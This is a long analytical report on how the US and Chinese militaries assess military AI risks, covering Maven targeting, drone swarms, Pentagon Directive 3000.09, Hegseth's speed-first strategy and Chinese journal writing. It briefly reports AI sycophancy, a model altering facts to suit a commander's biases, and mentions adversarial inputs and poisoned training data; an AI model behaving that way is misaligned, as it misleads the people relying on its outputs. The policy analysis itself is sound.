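# How the US and Chinese Militaries See the Risks of Military AI, and Whether Dialogue Can Identify New Ones

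## AI in the two militaries and the terms of the question

The United States and China are both building artificial intelligence (AI) into how their militaries gather intelligence, plan operations and choose targets. Officers and officials in each country have written about what could go wrong, and the two governments have begun to discuss it, most recently through an incident channel that Washington announced in September 2026. Outsiders know much less about how much the two militaries' concerns overlap, and even less about whether talks could identify risks that neither has considered.

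An AI-enabled military system is a weapon, sensor, command or analysis system in which a trained model does part of the work. A trained model is software that has learned its task from examples instead of following rules written by a programmer. The definition covers both a program that predicts when a truck will need a new gearbox and a drone that picks its own target, though much current use is closer to the maintenance program.

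### What the systems do

The Congressional Research Service's *Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, a briefing for the US Congress, lists predictive maintenance, intelligence analysis, planning support and matching personnel to jobs among the US military's uses of AI. The Pentagon counted 378 uses in February 2026, according to *Artificial Intelligence*, an October 2026 review by the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress.

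The best-known of them is Maven, which began in 2017 as a project for detecting objects in imagery and video. The present Maven Smart System, which the company Palantir develops and the government owns, also takes in intelligence reports and maps (Terrill 2026, *US Marine Corps makes Maven available service-wide*). It is a decision-support system, software that analyses information or recommends actions while a person formally decides. It is also a fielded system, meaning that operating forces use it, and they used it heavily in Operation Epic Fury, the 2026 US campaign against Iran. A Pentagon official told a conference that the number of users rose from about 50,000 in January to more than 100,000 in September (Harper 2026, *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System*). At the same event, the Pentagon's chief AI officer credited Maven with helping to strike 13,000 targets in 38 days.

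That is about 340 targets a day. Terrill gives an official figure of more than 2,000 targets in the first 96 hours, or about 500 a day. Both numbers come from the department that runs the system, and an outsider cannot tell from them how many of the targets the software proposed, how long a person looked at each, or how many were wrong.

A current Chinese example is the Atlas drone swarm, a weapon whose demonstration state television broadcast in March 2026. It consists of drones and three vehicles, one each for launch, command and support. *Drone swarm tech valued by both defense and civilian sectors* (Liang, 2026), a report in the state-run Global Times, cites a research institute of China Electronics Technology Group Corporation (CETC), a state-owned defence firm. The institute says that each drone in such a swarm controls itself and that the group's behaviour arises from exchanges among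 the drones. It warns that hundreds of drones flying together can look impressive without being effective in combat, and it describes China as still moving from small demonstrations to systematic deployment. A manufacturer has reasons to flatter its own field, so the admission that deployment is incomplete is probably the more reliable part of the account.

The two examples are not equivalent, because Maven has been used in a war, while Atlas has been shown on television. Much of the public evidence about the People's Liberation Army (PLA), the armed forces of the Chinese Communist Party, similarly shows systems on display or in training rather than in combat. Indian Defense News' *AI-Powered Loyal Wingmen Join Chinese Fighter Pilot Training* (2026) draws on PLA media to describe young pilots practising in simulators alongside "loyal wingmen", drones that fly with a crewed fighter. China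 Military Online's *Unmanned Equipment Deployed in Combat Training* (2026) is a video of soldiers exercising with robot dogs and small drones. A PLA purchase notice of July 2026 specified DeepSeek, a Chinese commercial model, for a training range where personnel rehearse cyber attacks. According to IANS's *China's military sought DeepSeek for cyber drills* (2026), two committees of the US House of Representatives found the notice but identified no live operation in which the PLA had used the model.

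Many American projects are also unfinished. *Pentaqon süni intellekti zirehli texnikaya və dəniz dronlarına inteqrasiya etməyi planlaşdırır* (2026), a summary of GAO findings by the Azerbaijani news agency Report, mentions sensors that would let a future infantry vehicle track hostile drones, and a system of AI agents for cyber operations that US Cyber Command is developing with Johns Hopkins University. Outsiders can still say more about what American forces have in service than about what Chinese forces have. Sam Bresnick, a researcher at Georgetown University, wrote for the Center for European Policy Analysis (CEPA) that it is impossible to know which country is ahead, or in which applications.

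### Whose views count

The American "military establishment" means the Pentagon, the commands that run operations, and the people who advise them. Within the Pentagon (the Department of Defense, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War), the Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Officer has the main responsibility for AI, while the services and defence agencies carry out most of the policy. The commands include Indo-Pacific Command, whose area takes in China, and Transportation Command, which moves troops and cargo. Some advisers work inside the forces, for example at the Air Force's China Aerospace Studies Institute. "The Pentagon's view" is often the view of one office, and a policy official, a commander short of time and an engineer who maintains the software will each notice different failures.

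The Central Military Commission, chaired by the party's general secretary, Xi Jinping, heads the PLA. Its Office for International Military Cooperation meets Pentagon officials for defence policy talks. Below the commission, the PLA's academies do much of the thinking about military AI and build some of the systems. Researchers at the Academy of Military Sciences ran a target-recognition model on tactical hardware in simulated naval operations, and the National University of Defense Technology worked on shrinking an image model to fit on a drone. Both examples come from a Reuters review of more than 80 papers and patents (Baptista, 2026, *Chinese military researchers tap US AI models to train defense systems*), which the Ukrainian outlet Головне в Україні summarised in *Китайські військові використовували моделі OpenAI та Anthropic для розвитку оборонного ШІ*. State firms such as CETC are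 also involved.

It has become harder to say who holds views at the top of this structure, and the commission's views on AI in 2024 may be a poor guide to its views now. In January 2026 China's defence ministry announced investigations of Zhang Youxia, a vice-chairman of the commission, and Liu Zhenli, the chief of its Joint Staff Department. Their removal left only Xi and Zhang Shengmin of the members who took office in 2022. Zhang Shengmin's background is in military discipline inspection, and he has not commanded troops in the field. The political scientist Jaehwan Lim made this point in an article that the Ukrainian agency UNIAN summarised (UNIAN's *Китай хоче замінити генералів штучним інтелектом, і це рецепт катастрофи*).

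Much of the published evidence comes from civilian think tanks rather than either military establishment, partly because of how the two countries talk to each other. Diplomats call talks between officials Track I, talks between non-officials Track II, and talks that include both officials and outside experts Track 1.5. Among this report's sources, Brookings' *Laying the groundwork for US-China AI dialogue* gives the longest account of a Track II exchange, between the Brookings Institution in Washington and a centre at Tsinghua University in Beijing. By February 2024 the two teams had met nine times, quietly and in neutral countries.

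Participants in such meetings may know serving officers well, but they do not command units or, in most cases, see classified test results. Because they chose to attend, they are also more likely than the average officer to think dialogue worthwhile. American scholars can publish attacks on Pentagon policy, so their views may differ from it. With Chinese scholars, the usual difficulty is telling private judgement from the official line. Think-tank papers are therefore evidence of what experts close to the military think, rather than what the military thinks, and are useful where better evidence is missing.

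### Terms that recur

Chinese strategists expect a form of war they call "intelligentized warfare", in which AI is central to sensing, command and combat, according to Stokes (2024) in *Military Artificial Intelligence, the People's Liberation Army, and U.S.-China Strategic Competition*, testimony to a US congressional commission. California Insider's *5 Key Findings From the Pentagon Report on China's Military* quotes a similar definition from the Pentagon. Stokes describes three stages of modernisation behind this form of war. Mechanization gives the force modern equipment, informatization links that equipment through networks, and intelligentization adds AI and related technologies. Since 2020 the PLA has aimed to pursue all three at once. *The People's Liberation Army's Perspectives on Artificial Intelligence* (Wang, Lathrop and colleagues, 2026), a review of more than 100 articles from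 PLA-related journals and newspapers, finds that the PLA wants AI for the "kill chain", the sequence from finding a target to striking it. It also finds that many PLA decision-makers are starting to recognise that the effort faces major obstacles.

Human control is the requirement that a person can decide on, supervise or stop an action. Specialists describe its degrees by where the person stands in relation to a loop of sensing, deciding and acting. With a human in the loop, the system cannot act until someone approves. With a human on the loop, it acts by itself while someone watches and can halt it. With the human out of the loop, nobody can intervene. Real systems fit these categories less neatly, and Stokes notes several levels between remote control and full autonomy. Maven formally has a human in the loop, since Pentagon strategy leaves decisions to military leaders, but at several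 hundred targets a day, approval could mean a thorough review or just a click. CETC includes planning and decision-making among the abilities by which to judge a swarm, which leaves open who approves a strike.

Automation bias is a user's tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking. A related problem is sycophancy, in which a model alters facts to suit the biases of the person asking. *China’s military warned against ‘dangers of AI sycophancy’ on the battlefield* (Liu, 2026) reports that the PLA's newspaper, PLA Daily, warned of this problem in June 2026. A commander who already expects an attack, and whose software skews its output towards that expectation, has two separate reasons to stop checking.

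Inadvertent escalation occurs when a conflict grows more serious although neither side intended it. Stokes gives the example of an autonomous drone whose action the other state interprets as a provocation. He also describes a slower route, in which AI helps each side attack the other's command links. Leaders on both sides may then fear losing control of their forces early in a crisis and feel pressure to use them first. Escalation involving AI can also be deliberate, as when leaders send drones on a mission they would have thought too dangerous for pilots.

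Engineers try to catch failures before a system is used through testing, evaluation, verification and validation (TEVV). They run the system under set conditions, judge the results, verify that it meets its specification, and validate that it suits its intended job. These steps depend on engineers correctly predicting the conditions of use.

### Risk, belief, declaration and second-hand belief

Writing on this subject often fails to distinguish four things: the actual risk, what officers believe about it, what governments declare, and what each side thinks the other believes. Nuclear forces illustrate why the distinction matters. Stokes reports that AI might one day process enough sensor data to track mobile missile launchers, and even submarines, which would make a country's deterrent easier to destroy. Whether it can do so depends on physics and engineering, and in 2024 he called the application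 theoretical but feasible in the medium term. Chinese experts already feared that the United States would gain this ability, and Stokes suggests that their fear may be one of several reasons for the growth of China's nuclear arsenal, so the belief can have effects even if the capability never arrives.

A single document can contain both declarations and second-hand beliefs. The preface to the U.S. Department of Defense's *Annual Report to Congress* (2025) denies any wish to "strangle, dominate, or humiliate China", a declaration for an audience that includes Beijing. A few pages later, the report states that Beijing still believes in a bipartisan American consensus on containing China. This is a second-hand belief because Americans are describing what the Chinese think of Americans. China also has a record of cancelling meetings, from which the report infers that Beijing uses military talks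 to reward and punish.

Military journalism is hard to classify. DroneXL's *China's PLA Studies Ukraine's Delta, but Its Officers Still Ask First* (2026) sets two views side by side. In November 2026, PLA Daily writers argued that drone warfare had become too fast for China's chain of command and pointed to Delta, Ukraine's battlefield software. US analysts doubted that the party would let officers decide for themselves. The PLA Daily article may be what its writers believe, but it is also partly a declaration because it appeared in an official newspaper. The American doubt is second-hand belief, which even careful analysts find difficult. Stokes thought that PLA commanders might distrust AI because they cannot see how it reaches its answers, or that Chinese leaders might trust it more than they trust people, and he did not claim to know which.

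### Risks on paper and risks in use

Some risks are foreseeable, meaning that someone who knows the technology and past crises could list them before anyone fields the system. Stokes listed some in his testimony: faster machines leave leaders less time, poor data leads to poor advice, and autonomous vehicles malfunction. He added that it was too early to know all the risks. This is partly because some risks are emergent, meaning that they come from how a system interacts with its users, its data, an adversary and other software, and these interactions do not occur until people start using the system.

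The Iran campaign is an example of how quickly that can happen. In its first two weeks, specialists on the operations floor of US Transportation Command built about 33 AI tools, each with a working version due within 24 hours, and connected them to Maven. About half remained in use. The Vanguard USA's *Transcom built about 33 AI apps in Iran war, official says* relies on one official for this account and does not independently confirm it. If the account is roughly right, no test programme that ended before the war could have examined those tools, because nobody had thought of them yet. Data can also combine in unplanned ways. According to Homeland Security News Wire's *The Data Is the Target*, US forces nearly boarded a Chinese commercial ship after an AI system drawing on both secret and public sources misled analysts about the ship's cargo.

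The PLA has fewer occasions to learn this way. The Star's *How quickly is China learning from the Ukraine war’s latest drone tactics?* (2026) rates the PLA's study of the war in Ukraine as the most systematic by any outside power, but notes the limits of learning from a war that China is not fighting. Simulators mostly reproduce the difficulties their designers thought to include. This may be a particular problem for swarms, because their makers advertise group behaviour that arises from interaction among the drones.

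The line between the two sorts of risk is not sharp. Everyone recognized bad data as a risk before the ship incident, but probably not the particular way that mixed sources led to a near-boarding. A "new" risk may therefore be a category that nobody had named, or only an unsuspected way for a familiar risk to occur. The second is a much easier standard for any dialogue to meet, though such a risk may matter as much to the people it affects.

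The remaining questions are how far the American and Chinese militaries differ in what they believe could go wrong with military AI, and whether talks between them can identify risks that neither had listed before.

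## What official documents say about the risks

The Pentagon's most detailed public account of how an AI-enabled weapon could fail is an internal rulebook, Directive 3000.09, first issued in 2012. The latest public version, the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), is mainly about preventing "unintended engagements", which are uses of force against people or things that the commander or operator did not mean to hit. These include collateral damage beyond what the law of war and the commander's intent allow.

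The directive's glossary lists many causes of failure. Some come from users and builders, including human error, a confusing interface, broken hardware, faulty code and lost communications. Others come from an enemy, including jamming, decoys, false signals, cyberattacks and tampering with suppliers. The last item, "unanticipated situations on the battlefield", covers causes the drafters could not list. The testing rules address the same problem by requiring engineers to analyse "unanticipated emergent behavior". They also call for monitoring after fielding and for software that engineers can correct quickly.

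The document defines minimizing failure as reducing unintended engagements to an acceptable level, not to zero, while still accomplishing the mission. It gives no figure for that level.

The directive requires approval for weapons that choose their own targets but does not ban them. Three senior officials must approve such a weapon before formal development, and three must approve it again before fielding. It needs further approval if its algorithms, missions, surroundings, targets or likely countermeasures change substantially. Weapons that fire only at targets an operator has selected are exempt, and so are supervised systems that defend bases, ships or vehicles by shooting at incoming threats. The deputy secretary can waive the review in cases of urgent military need.

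Two kinds of risk fall largely outside these rules. The directive excludes cyber capabilities and anything that is not a weapon system, so it probably doesn't cover decision-support software such as Maven, even though that software may have shaped thousands of strikes in Iran. *Defining Autonomy*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, argues for treating the software-driven kill chain as a weapon system in its own right. The directive also leaves out escalation between states. If a drone hits the target its commander chose, and the other side mistakes the strike for the start of a larger attack, the strike is not an unintended engagement under the directive's definition.

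President Trump's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) ordered the Pentagon on 5 June to update the directive within 90 days, by 3 September, and to review it every year after that. According to CSIS, the directive had never had a fixed revision cycle before. NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate* describes how this fairly obscure document became the centre of a Washington argument over whether the rules for AI in bombing are adequate. No reissued text appears to have become public by early December, and the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* gives January 2023 as the date of the last update. The Pentagon may have finished a new version without releasing it. The 2023 text remains the best public statement of what American officials think could go wrong with an autonomous weapon.

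### The risk of moving slowly

Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, ranked the dangers differently. In an AI strategy sent to senior leaders and commanders on 9 January 2026, he told them to accept that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment" (Department of War, 2026). Alignment usually means how closely a model's behaviour matches what its makers and users intend. Hegseth did not define the term or describe what imperfect alignment might cause a weapon or targeting tool to do.

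The practical instructions follow from that ranking. The Pentagon's chief AI officer must get the newest commercial models to the forces within 30 days of their public release. A "Barrier Removal Board" meets monthly and can waive any requirement not set by statute. Hegseth listed test and evaluation among the areas where "blockers" must be removed, along with contracting, hiring and data sharing. The chief AI officer ranks projects by speed and impact, and measures how quickly they are deployed and how much people use them. The public text includes no metric for errors. The word "escalate" appears twice, both times about referring internal disputes to more senior officials rather than about armed conflict.

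Hegseth planned to deal with failures by having small teams put software in operators' hands, collect complaints within days and release corrections faster than an enemy can adapt. This is a reasonable way to improve a planning tool whose mistakes are obvious and do little harm, but it is poorly suited to a fault that appears only in a crisis, when the first sign of it might be a sunken ship. There is also a case for speed, since soldiers can die when a better system arrives late. But the memo contains no estimate of the risks of moving too fast or too slowly, so its ranking of them is a judgment call.

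It is also unclear how the strategy fits with Directive 3000.09. The directive requires new testing when software changes, so a model that changes every month would need a lot of testing. The new board appears able to waive parts of the directive because it is not a statute, although the directive has its own waiver process.

Hegseth repeated the ranking in public. In Air University's *War Department SWAT Team Removes Barriers to Efficient AI Development*, he describes barriers in several areas, including test and evaluation, as "operational risks, not simply bureaucratic inconveniences". Testing is usually seen as a way to reduce operational risk because it can find faults, but Hegseth was counting the time it takes as a risk of its own.

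A later memo is milder, though it covers only counter-drone weapons and sensors. ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment* reports that Hegseth told commanders on 28 September to weigh the risk of delay alongside the risk of using a system. An official who rejects a request must sign an explanation, and lawyers should finish weapon reviews within 10 days of receiving the information they need. If tests suggest the risk is low or manageable, officials will grant interim approval while the paperwork continues. The danger of delay is easy to see here, because drones may attack an undefended base that same night.

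The president's June memorandum is mostly about faster adoption, and it blames earlier administrations for "undue bureaucracy". But it also requires national security agencies to ensure that their AI is reliable, robust, steerable and controllable, and it defines each term. Controllability, for example, is the ability to monitor what a system does and correct it when necessary. The Pentagon and the intelligence agencies had 120 days to submit standard methods for test, evaluation, verification and validation (TEVV). Slow adoption is the chief danger in Hegseth's strategy. It is also the most prominent concern in American policy as a whole, but the older engineering concerns remain.

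The June memorandum removed some protections by rescinding National Security Memorandum 25, which President Biden had signed in October 2024, and its associated guidance. The guidance included a framework that barred agencies from using AI to remove the human from decisions to launch nuclear weapons. The same rule may appear in other policies or in the classified annex that Trump ordered, so its absence from the public memorandum does not show that policy on nuclear weapons has changed.

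The memorandum also defines "AI incident response", but its public provisions never use the term. The definition covers malfunctions, attacks and losses of data or performance. It does not clearly cover a system that works as designed but nearly causes a clash.

Another fear that has become prominent is that a company could switch off or restrict a model during a war. Hegseth's strategy calls for models with no usage limits beyond those set by law, and the June memorandum tells agencies to ensure that no company or adversary can disable, degrade or secretly alter a system that troops depend on. The background is a dispute with the AI company Anthropic. According to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*, the company refused contract changes that would have removed safeguards against using its models in fully autonomous weapons and domestic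 mass surveillance, and the Pentagon took coercive action against it in February and March. Anthropic thought those uses were dangerous, but the Pentagon was worried about a supplier having a veto.

### The offices behind the rules

Directive 3000.09 relies partly on the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation, whose office judges whether weapons work in realistic conditions. The directive has that office approve test plans for major programmes, oversee standards for realistic tests and decide what data to collect once a weapon is in service. In May 2025 Hegseth ordered the office cut to 30 civilians, 15 military personnel and one senior leader, about half its previous size, saying it duplicated work done elsewhere. The armed services still run their own tests, but Congress created the independent office in the 1980s because the services also want the weapons they are testing.

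The Pentagon authorized ten posts for its Responsible AI Division in 2023 but had filled only three by February 2026, according to the GAO review published that October. In April, 29 of the 64 actions in the Pentagon's responsible-AI plan were still incomplete, according to UA.News' *GAO*, which relays an account by Defense News. The council that coordinates the work did not meet between the end of 2024 and August 2025. Officials told GAO that other work had taken priority, including guidance on generative AI. The Pentagon accepted GAO's recommendation to address the staffing problem, but the officials in charge said they did not expect to fill the vacancies while their office was being reorganized.

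Some of this began before the 2026 strategy. The council stopped meeting before the present administration took office, and by then the division had been entitled to ten people for more than a year. Leaders now describe some of this work as an obstacle, which makes a recovery less likely.

GAO also surveyed officials on ten AI projects, including tools for identifying targets and processing surveillance. KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) gives some of the answers. Six of the ten said their teams had identified risks in using the project in operations. Four said the project's requirements did not align with the Pentagon's responsible-AI tenets, and three did not know whether anyone would monitor the system continuously after deployment. Ten projects out of several hundred are not a representative sample, and some were at an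 early stage. Most teams had taken at least first steps towards following the tenets, which are non-binding guidance. The six reports of risks may be a good sign, since they show that those teams had looked for them. It is more worrying that three officials did not know about monitoring, because under the directive the Pentagon is supposed to use monitoring to find behaviour that its tests missed.

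### What each government tells other countries

Comparing an internal American directive with a Chinese diplomatic paper would exaggerate the differences, since the directive assigns tasks to named officials and the paper addresses foreign governments. The Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy is a closer American counterpart to the Chinese paper. The State Department launched it in February 2023 and revised it that November. China is not among the more than 50 states that have endorsed it.

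The declaration is voluntary. It asks states to review new capabilities for legality, put senior officials in charge of the most consequential uses, and test systems throughout their life cycles. The risks it names include unintended bias, accidents and automation bias. It also asks states to check that systems that keep learning after they are fielded have not lost or weakened critical safety features as a result. Much of this restates Directive 3000.09 for other countries, but the declaration adds automation bias by name and covers decision-support systems as well as weapons. The February text also called for human control over decisions to use nuclear weapons, but the November text dropped this.

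China set out its position on regulating military applications of AI in a paper it submitted in December 2021 to a conference of the UN Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons. The paper begins with relations between states, urging countries, especially major ones, not to seek absolute military advantage through AI. It names four dangers: strategic miscalculation, loss of mutual trust, escalation of conflict, and damage to strategic stability, a condition in which no nuclear power has a strong reason to strike first. The American declaration has no comparable list.

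The rest of the Chinese paper is closer to the American texts than its opening suggests. It calls for weapons that remain under human control and that people can stop, for better safety assessment, for trained operators, and for restraint in using immature technology that could do serious harm. An American test engineer would probably agree with most of this but find it too brief. The paper contains no procedure, names no office, and does not explain how to judge whether a technology is immature.

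Chinese diplomats had been more specific about weapons that choose their own targets. In 2018 China told the same UN forum that it favoured a ban on the use of fully autonomous lethal weapons, though not on their development. It listed five features of such a weapon: it is lethal, acts without human intervention throughout the process, cannot be stopped once started, kills regardless of conditions or targets, and evolves, learning from its surroundings in ways that exceed human expectations. A 2022 working paper used similar features to separate unacceptable autonomous weapons from acceptable ones. Hardly any military would want a weapon with all five features, so a ban based on this definition would forbid very little. The fifth feature is an official Chinese description of emergent risk, close to the "unanticipated emergent behavior" that American testers must look for.

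China's arms control white paper of November 2025 discusses military AI alongside outer space and cyberspace, as fields where international rules are still forming. It largely repeats the language China used in 2021, calling for prudence by major powers and human control, and opposing the pursuit of absolute advantage. US documents changed a great deal over the same four years. The Chinese language may have changed little because officials firmly hold these views, or because nobody saw a reason to revise agreed wording.

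Neither the position paper nor the white paper, both written for foreign readers, presents the loss of party control as an AI risk. The party's constitution and China's National Defence Law place the armed forces under the party's leadership, which party documents call "absolute". An AI system could threaten that arrangement even if it never harmed anyone by mistake. For example, a swarm that reliably carried out a local commander's wishes would meet the 2021 paper's requirement for human control, but it might still alarm a party that wants decisions made higher up. This concern is an inference from how the party controls the military, and PLA authors' writing on the subject for one another is better evidence.

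The American memorandum of June 2026 is faintly similar in that it insists on protecting the "constitutional chain of command". Both governments care about who controls military AI as well as whether it works. Washington worries that a software supplier could rival its authority, while Beijing has traditionally had that worry about the army itself.

### Votes and summits

Governments also state positions by voting and signing, and their votes and signatures have changed over time. Since 2023, the Netherlands, South Korea and Spain have each hosted a summit on responsible AI in the military domain, and each summit ended with a non-binding text. The UN General Assembly has voted repeatedly on autonomous weapons.

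| Occasion | United States | China |
|---|---|---|
| The Hague summit, call to action, February 2023 | Endorsed | Endorsed |
| Political Declaration, November 2023 | Sponsored | Did not endorse |
| General Assembly resolution on autonomous weapons, December 2023 | In favour | Abstained |
| Seoul summit, blueprint for action, September 2024 | Endorsed | Did not endorse |
| General Assembly resolution on autonomous weapons, December 2025 | Against | Not among the opponents |
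| A Coruña summit declaration, February 2026 | Did not endorse | Did not endorse |
| Geneva conference on autonomous weapons, November 2026 | Opposed binding rules | Not among the reported opponents |

Until 2024 the United States supported these texts, and China endorsed only the vaguest of the summit documents. In February 2026, 35 of the 85 countries at the Spanish summit endorsed its declaration, but neither the United States nor China did. China had already declined to endorse the more detailed document in Seoul, while the American position changed with the administration in January 2025. The votes are a weak guide to military opinion, because a new administration gave engineers who test missiles for the Pentagon no reason to change their minds about software faults.

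The Geneva conference shows that a state can sometimes avoid revealing its position. *UN talks fail to ban AI 'Killer Robots'* (The News International, 2026) reports that the 128 parties to the conventional weapons convention agreed on 21 November to work towards an accord by 2028, but did not settle whether it would be legally binding. Nearly 100 countries had wanted binding rules soon, and the International Committee of the Red Cross had asked for a draft within a year. *We Like War Too Much to Agree on Autonomous Weapon Regulations* (Mother Jones, 2026) names the United States, Israel and Russia among the arms producers that objected. Neither account names China as an opponent, but this is not evidence of Chinese support, because the convention works by consensus and a government that dislikes a proposal can keep quiet while another blocks it.

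States find it harder to hide their positions in General Assembly votes, because each state's choice goes on record, but the resolutions do not bind anyone's armed forces. *163 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons*, published by Stop Killer Robots, a coalition that campaigns for a treaty, shows how broad the support can be. A vote in favour suggests that a government wanted to stand with the majority, but governments may abstain for almost any reason.

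### Declarations as strategy

A sceptic would say that both governments publish these texts to restrain each other or win over third countries, and that their worries about AI have little to do with it. China's 2021 paper fits this reading well. A call to give up absolute military advantage demands most from the country that is ahead, and in 2021 most observers thought that was the United States. A ban on using fully autonomous weapons, defined so narrowly, would please the many countries that want a treaty while leaving Chinese laboratories free to keep developing autonomous weapons. The position paper's appeals for technology to remain open to developing countries are aimed at much the same audience.

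The American and Chinese governments each present the other as reckless and draw conclusions that suit their own programmes. The Political Declaration lists practices that the Pentagon had mostly adopted already, so endorsing it required little change from Washington. It also gave allies something to sign that was not a treaty, and drew attention to China's absence. The June 2026 memorandum asserts that America's competitors use military AI "with little regard for appropriate human oversight", offers no evidence for this, and orders faster adoption.

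Sceptical and sincere readings of official warnings rarely conflict, because a government can have a strategic motive for a warning and still believe it, so evidence of the motive does not show that the belief is false. China might warn about strategic stability because it wants to slow the United States down or because it fears an American lead, and it could easily have both reasons. An American official can believe in testing and also enjoy pointing out that China has not signed.

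An official text is better evidence of a government's views if it limits what that government can do or exposes it to criticism, and if it was not written only for foreigners. Directive 3000.09 requires American officials to delay weapons that they want, so it is better evidence of real concern than a non-binding resolution. Hegseth's strategy was an order to his own subordinates, and its line about imperfect alignment gave critics abroad something to use against the United States. A government writing only for foreigners would probably have left that line out, so the strategy is fairly good evidence of what the Pentagon's leadership wants, though Hegseth may also have been writing for the technology industry or for Beijing. The main Chinese texts are all diplomatic. The PLA does not publish an equivalent of the directive, so outsiders cannot check whether its internal rules include the concerns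 about miscalculation and immature technology that Chinese diplomats express.

Declarations are good evidence of commitments because a later breach is visible. They also give negotiators words to start from. Officials in both countries now write that AI must be reliable and controllable, even if the two sides mean different things by those words. Readers can also use dated texts to track changes, such as the withdrawal of the 2024 memorandum or the American vote in 2025.

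Official documents are poor evidence of what people believe. In the same year that Hegseth told his department to worry more about delay than about imperfect alignment, officials on six of the ten projects GAO surveyed said their teams had found risks in operational use.

The texts are also poor evidence of practice. The public wording of Directive 3000.09 has not changed since January 2023, although the test office it depends on has lost about half its staff. Outsiders know about many of the American shortfalls because GAO can question Pentagon officials and publish the answers. No auditor publishes comparable findings about the PLA. The gap between what China declares and what its forces do could be larger or smaller than the American one, and outsiders cannot measure it from China's official documents.

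## What Chinese military authors write and what the PLA buys

Besides China's official documents, outsiders can read what officers, engineers and academics write about military AI in Chinese journals, and the PLA's advertisements for some of the AI it wants to buy. Much of what English-language readers know about these articles and advertisements comes from the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research centre at Georgetown University in Washington.

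In a 2020 study, *Chinese Perspectives on AI and Future Military Capabilities*, CSET argued that leaders' statements may be "cheap talk", words with little consequence for the speaker, so it read journal articles by people who work on the technology day to day. A sceptic can read China's 2021 position paper as an attempt to restrain Washington. It is harder to see what Beijing would gain abroad from experts at a naval academy complaining, in Chinese, that the military still records some of its data on paper.

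### From an article to a claim about the PLA

*China's Military AI Roadblocks* (Bresnick, 2024) bases its findings on such complaints. To collect them, Bresnick searched the China National Knowledge Infrastructure, a large database of Chinese journals, for articles from 2020 to 2022 whose titles or abstracts contained certain pairs of keywords. He discarded those that were not about military AI and read the remaining 130 in full. Fifty-nine discussed obstacles to developing or fielding the technology, and he studied these most closely.

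Six of the seven keyword pairs combined AI or machine learning with deterrence, nuclear weapons or strategic stability, and the seventh combined AI with weapons. A search like this is good at finding authors who worry about nuclear crises, but it will miss an article on planning software that mentions neither weapons nor deterrence. In the published list, the Chinese terms beside "nuclear weapons" mean "deterrence", which appears to be a mistake. The mistake may be only in the list, and the broader search for AI and weapons would have found many of the nuclear articles anyway.

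Bresnick chose the 59 articles because they discuss obstacles, so they cannot show how common pessimism is in the PLA. Bresnick left out more than half of the 130 articles on military AI.

For each of the 59, Bresnick logged the authors' concerns, the difficulties they described and their recommendations. He often had to infer problems, because open criticism of the PLA can damage a career. Where an author only recommended an improvement, he treated it as evidence that the PLA needs to make progress there. This is reasonable, but it probably also counts some routine requests, since engineers in any country recommend better equipment.

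The Chinese word *anquan* can mean either "safety" or "security", and Bresnick chose the translation from context. An English reader could therefore think an author was worried about accidents when the author was worried about hackers.

Affiliates of the PLA or its academies wrote only 20 of the 59 articles, though more than three-quarters appeared in journals run by the PLA, the defence industry or other government bodies. People in the defence industry wrote 16, academics at civilian universities wrote 12, and eight of the other 11 gave no affiliation. Bresnick makes no claim about the articles' influence. In *How Chinese Strategists Think AI Will Power a Military Leap Ahead*, Bassler and Noon (2021) call the writings of Chinese military theorists "not authoritative".

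An author can know a lot about one subject and little about another. The complaint about paper records comes from an article on naval gunnery by experts at the Dalian Naval Academy. They are probably reliable on how the navy keeps firing data but may know nothing about how the Central Military Commission thinks about nuclear risk.

### What the authors worried about

Most of the authors were enthusiastic about military AI. They expected it to speed up decisions, make strikes more precise and let China catch up with or overtake the United States, which most of them thought was ahead. A group from Tsinghua University described Chinese military AI as still in its infancy, which Bresnick thinks is probably an overstatement.

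They trusted existing systems much less. Some wrote that users would not accept recommendations they could not explain, or that commanders might lose control of a system. Others warned that a neural network trained on too little data would fail in new conditions, or that an enemy could deceive it with adversarial samples (inputs designed to cause errors).

Chinese military authors were particularly concerned about the shortage of data because China has not fought a war in more than four decades. Some pointed out that exercises lack the scale and intensity of combat, so a system trained on them may behave differently in battle. Even combat data might be hard to use, since nobody can reliably label events that an enemy is trying to disguise. They proposed remedies that included simulation, methods that learn from small samples, and help from commercial firms.

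Much of the rest is about equipment. Authors complained that Chinese sensors were worse than foreign ones, especially underwater, and that the PLA had trouble combining radar, optical and sonar data. They described links to drones as slow, fragile and easy to jam. They also feared that intruders could paralyse a network, tamper with an algorithm or contaminate training data without anyone noticing.

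Several authors thought the PLA's standards and testing were too weak for AI. They wrote that tests were expensive and sometimes unsafe, and that nobody could test an autonomous weapon in every situation it might meet. Some wanted manufacturers to test each component alone and then in combination with others. A drone, for example, would have to pass tests on its own and then as part of a swarm. This is a practical response to emergent risk, but it can only reveal interactions that occur during the tests.

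Bresnick also reports fears that untrustworthy AI could start or escalate a war, kill civilians or fire on friendly forces. One article said that AI could not tell combatants from non-combatants. Others warned of false alarms, and of cyber or autonomous attacks on nuclear command systems. Bresnick says much less about civilian deaths and friendly fire than about data or communications. His study is therefore better evidence that some authors raised these dangers than of how seriously they took them.

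Most of the authors he cites believed that AI and related technologies could damage strategic stability. CSET's *Could AI Lead to the Escalation of Conflict?* emphasizes this finding and describes many Chinese experts as afraid of rapid and uncontrollable escalation. The fear is probably real, but it is hard to judge how widespread it is because "strategic stability" was one of the search terms.

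On the whole, the authors who work closest to the hardware seem to have written more about whether it works than about whether it might start a war. Many of the articles Bresnick cites on control and escalation appeared in journals of law or international relations. For the claim that people may be unable to control AI fully, he cites an article on crimes involving AI weapons and another, in the *Journal of Karamay*, on the law of war. The complaints about data and equipment come more often from engineers and military academies. Exceptions include a warning about accidents, published in a missile journal, and an article in *National Defense Technology* on the risks of AI in nuclear systems.

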